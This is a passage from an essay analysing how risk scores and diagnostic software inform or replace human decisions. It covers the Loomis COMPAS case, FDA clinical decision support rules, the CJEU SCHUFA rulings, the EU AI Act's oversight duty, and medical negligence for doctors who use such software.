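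He complained first that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This answers only part of his complaint. If the form said 12 arrests and he had only 11, he could correct it, but he couldn't find out whether the extra arrest had affected his score.

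He also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own character and conduct, not on data about other people. The court agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence determined by the score might violate due process. But it thought a judge who weighed the score along with other factors would still be sentencing the individual. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

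Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides couldn't agree on how it did so, because the method was secret. The court decided that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. The court upheld the sentence, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### A score that may not decide anything

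The Wisconsin Supreme Court has barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may use the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply together. A judge choosing between prison and probation is largely deciding whether the defendant can live safely in the community under supervision. She may consider the score in answering that question but may not use it to decide whether he goes to prison, even though her answer to the first question could settle the second.

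The trial judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The higher court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". If so, the score didn't affect the sentence and therefore didn't inform it. Yet the court also welcomed COMPAS as a source of more complete information for judges. If judges may not let a score change the sentence, the score can't improve it, but it could still improve the terms of supervision, such as drug testing, which the court lets judges use scores to set.

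The judge could also have been mistaken about how the score affected him. He was answering a challenge to his own sentence, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the score. In the later trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, a different tool did change which defendants had to pay bail.

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that readers would misunderstand it. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, which means weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, which means depending on it.

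This distinction fails in close cases. Suppose a judge gives probation to defendants whose risk of reoffending she puts below 40%. From the file alone, she estimates one man's risk at 35%. His score raises her estimate to 45%, and she sends him to prison. She has only weighed the score, as Roggensack allows, but the sentence depended on it, because weighing a score means letting it change the sentence in some cases.

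### Warnings without numbers

The court also required any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS assessment to warn the judge about the following:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
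- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But a judge who reads that a defendant scored 8, followed by five reasons for caution, still needs to know how often people with that score reoffend in Wisconsin, and whether the rate differs by race, before she can decide what to believe about him. Without those numbers, she might ignore the score or the warnings and not know which was the bigger mistake. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

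Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. This would at least give an appeal court some reasoning to examine. But she also admitted that her own court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief, which she called a mistake. A trial judge with a crowded schedule is unlikely to evaluate the tool better than a state's highest court could after a full appeal.

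### When a doctor can check the reasons

American law on medical software is more concerned with what the manufacturer intends than with what the doctor says afterwards. Since December 2016, a federal statute has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

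1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

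The fourth condition comes closest to requiring a doctor to judge for herself. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing the patients the software is for, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how they developed and tested the algorithm. This information is more useful than the warnings in Loomis, because a doctor can use the algorithm's test results to decide how far to trust a recommendation.

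But the condition depends on the maker's intent rather than the doctor's behavior. If a company explained each recommendation well, and a tired doctor accepted them all without opening the explanations, the software would presumably still be exempt.

The condition also excludes a way of using software that can be sensible. A doctor may know that a program is more accurate than she is, read its output, believe it and act on it. The output has informed her decision, even though she relied primarily on it and couldn't have reconstructed its reasons. The law requires independence, which is different from being informed. A doctor who carefully checks the program's reasons and wrongly rejects them is also independent.

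Under the third condition, the FDA lets software "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but not "replace or direct" the professional's judgement. It treats informing and influencing alike, so long as the doctor decides. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction normally fails this condition. But in its 2026 guidance, the agency says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation if just one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program can qualify if it estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood results, but not if it predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

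The agency has also changed how it treats urgency. In earlier guidance, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of that language and now considers urgency and the level of automation when it asks whether a doctor can review the software's reasons. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, reports that the agency has moved its concern about automation bias to the same step. This seems the right place for it, since a doctor with ten seconds to act can't review the software's reasons.

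### Where the mole program falls

A program that analyses pictures of moles fails the first condition, so none of this helps its makers. The FDA's definition of medical images specifically mentions dermatology, and it includes pictures taken for another reason if software then analyses them for a medical purpose. Even a program that only measured a mole would be a device, however clearly its results were explained and however carefully the doctor checked them.

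The FDA could treat software that works from a doctor's description differently from software that analyzes an image. In one of the agency's examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for her to review. By analogy, a program that suggested melanoma after a dermatologist typed in "ragged edge, doubled in size since March" might not be regulated as a device, but one that reached the same conclusion from a photograph would be.

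The distinction makes sense because of what the doctor can check, though it looks arbitrary from the two outputs alone. She knows whether the edge is ragged because she described it herself, and she can look up whether growth is a sign of melanoma. She can't identify everything in the photograph that affected a network's score. When she can't check the reasons, the regulator looks for evidence that the device works, as it did with DermaSensor. This resembles the reliabilist view that a belief needs a reliable source more than an explanation. A device can pass this review and still mislead a doctor who misunderstands its score.

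The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, classifies medical software differently, by whether its output informs a doctor's management of a patient, drives it, or is itself the basis for immediate diagnosis or treatment. Software that helps a doctor diagnose a mole or decide whom to refer would usually count as driving management, while software that diagnoses the mole by itself would belong to the third and highest category. The National Law Review noted that the FDA left this framework out of its 2022 guidance.

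In this scheme, "informing" means having a weaker or less immediate effect on care. The categories describe how important an output is to what happens next, which matters to a regulator worried about harm, but not how the output has its effect. A score that persuades a doctor to operate tomorrow would count as driving her decision, even if she understood it perfectly and it informed her in the ordinary sense.

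### When a score is already a decision

European law deals with the influence of scores more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company might try to avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends.

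The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender refused a man credit based on his SCHUFA score, and he asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete data about him. SCHUFA could say that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

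In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU decided that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that treating the score as only preparation for a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exception applied.

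The test improves on the one in Loomis because a court can look at how often the bank refuses people with low scores. That rate is much harder to fake than a loan officer's claim that he would have refused the man anyway.

But the test can't show why the bank follows the scores. A loan officer who clicks "refuse" without reading the file draws strongly on them, and so does one who thinks about each score and reaches the same answer, though the scores have informed only the second. It also doesn't show whether people who depart from a score have good reasons. The bail judges who often overrode their tool were not drawing strongly on it, but most of them did worse than the tool.

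It is also unclear how far the ruling applies outside lending. If a dermatologist removes almost every mole that a program classifies as malignant because she has examined each one and agrees, it would be odd to conclude that the program made her decisions. But if she removes them without examining them, the patient has the same complaint as the man who was refused credit.

The CJEU returned to credit scores in 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. Such an explanation would be more useful to Lucie, Cappelen and Dever's mortgage applicant,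 than the diagram her bank showed her. But the right belongs to the person affected by the decision, and it doesn't ensure that the loan officer understands the score.

### A duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

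Of all these rules, this one comes closest to describing what a professional must do in her own mind to be informed, but it requires only that she be able to do it. A doctor who could override a program but never considers it may satisfy the rule just as fully as one who examines every case. Making a professional aware of automation bias has the same weakness as the warnings in Loomis, because knowing that people trust programs too much doesn't tell her whether she is trusting this one too much in a given case.

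The duty doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What a careful doctor owes her patient

A patient can already sue a doctor for negligently missing a cancer. In England, a doctor usually isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts and that has a logical basis. A patient might argue that disagreeing with a program no longer has a logical basis once the program is more accurate than most doctors.

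Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, rejects this argument because a program that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor with a particular patient, and one with good results overall can still have bad results for a minority. Berz thinks a doctor has to justify departing from a program's advice only if the hospital is using the program lawfully, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave the advice, and the program has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service.

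Even then, she may disagree if she has a good reason, such as a feature of the patient that the program wasn't designed for. She can also be negligent for agreeing too readily. If a heat map highlights an area that doesn't fit the diagnosis, for example, Berz thinks she may have to check it by other means.

Berz describes a screen that displays "malignancy risk: 0.72", almost the same output as the 73% in Cappelen and Dever's example. The screen should also show which of the patient's features produced the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike the people in the training data. The last would be particularly useful because it could help the doctor see when the program's record is a poor guide to her patient.

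The requirement that the doctor understand the program's reasons is harder to defend. It depends on methods such as LIME, SHAP and heat maps, which often don't help people recognise mistakes. It could also protect a doctor who ignored a good warning. In the earlier example of a specialist's clinic, a mole that the program flagged and the doctor thought harmless had about a 16% chance of being cancerous. The doctor can see that a one-in-six chance of cancer should be investigated without knowing why the program flagged the mole. Berz herself cites an English case, *Marriott v West Midlands*, to show that even a small chance of serious harm can make it indefensible not to refer a patient.

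Berz's proposal about records seems stronger. She wants doctors to document how they accepted, modified or rejected an output, and she argues that courts could hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. She compares this to a case in which an employer had failed to measure noise at work, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. If a doctor wrote down her own opinion before seeing the output, and her reasons afterwards, a court would have better evidence of whether the output informed her than if it asked her years later. The record wouldn't be conclusive, since she could write down reasons that hadn't affected her decision, but she would have to write them before she knew that the patient had cancer.

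### When nobody reads the output

Berz assumes that a professional assesses even a very advanced system's output before anyone acts on it. But DERM, skin software that British hospitals already use, can discharge some patients with harmless-looking lesions without a clinician reading their pictures. Because Britain has left the EU, neither the SCHUFA ruling nor the AI Act binds British hospitals that use DERM.

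A rule that protects a doctor's independent judgement can't protect a patient whom the software discharges without a doctor reviewing the case. The important human decisions come earlier, when the company sets the cut-off and the hospital decides which patients the software may discharge. The people making those decisions may be very well informed about how often the program misses a cancer, but its output about a particular patient can't inform them because the program hasn't assessed that patient yet.

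Suppose the specialist's clinic let its program discharge everyone whose mole it didn't flag. Of 1,000 patients, it would send home 580, and 20 of them would have cancer. If the specialist looked at those 580 moles herself, she would catch 16 of the 20, but she would also wrongly suspect 112 harmless ones. A real system should have a much more cautious cut-off than this imaginary one, so it would miss fewer cancers and leave fewer for her to catch. The hospital might reasonably decide that her time would save more lives elsewhere.

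The patient may be the only person whom the output informs. If he receives a letter saying his mole is harmless, he may believe it and decide not to seek a second opinion. If the program is reliable, its output has then informed his decision, though not the decision to discharge him, which the program had already made. He may also have wrongly assumed that a dermatologist looked at the picture, and so misunderstood what kind of evidence he has. The letter should tell him that nobody did, and what to do if the mole changes.
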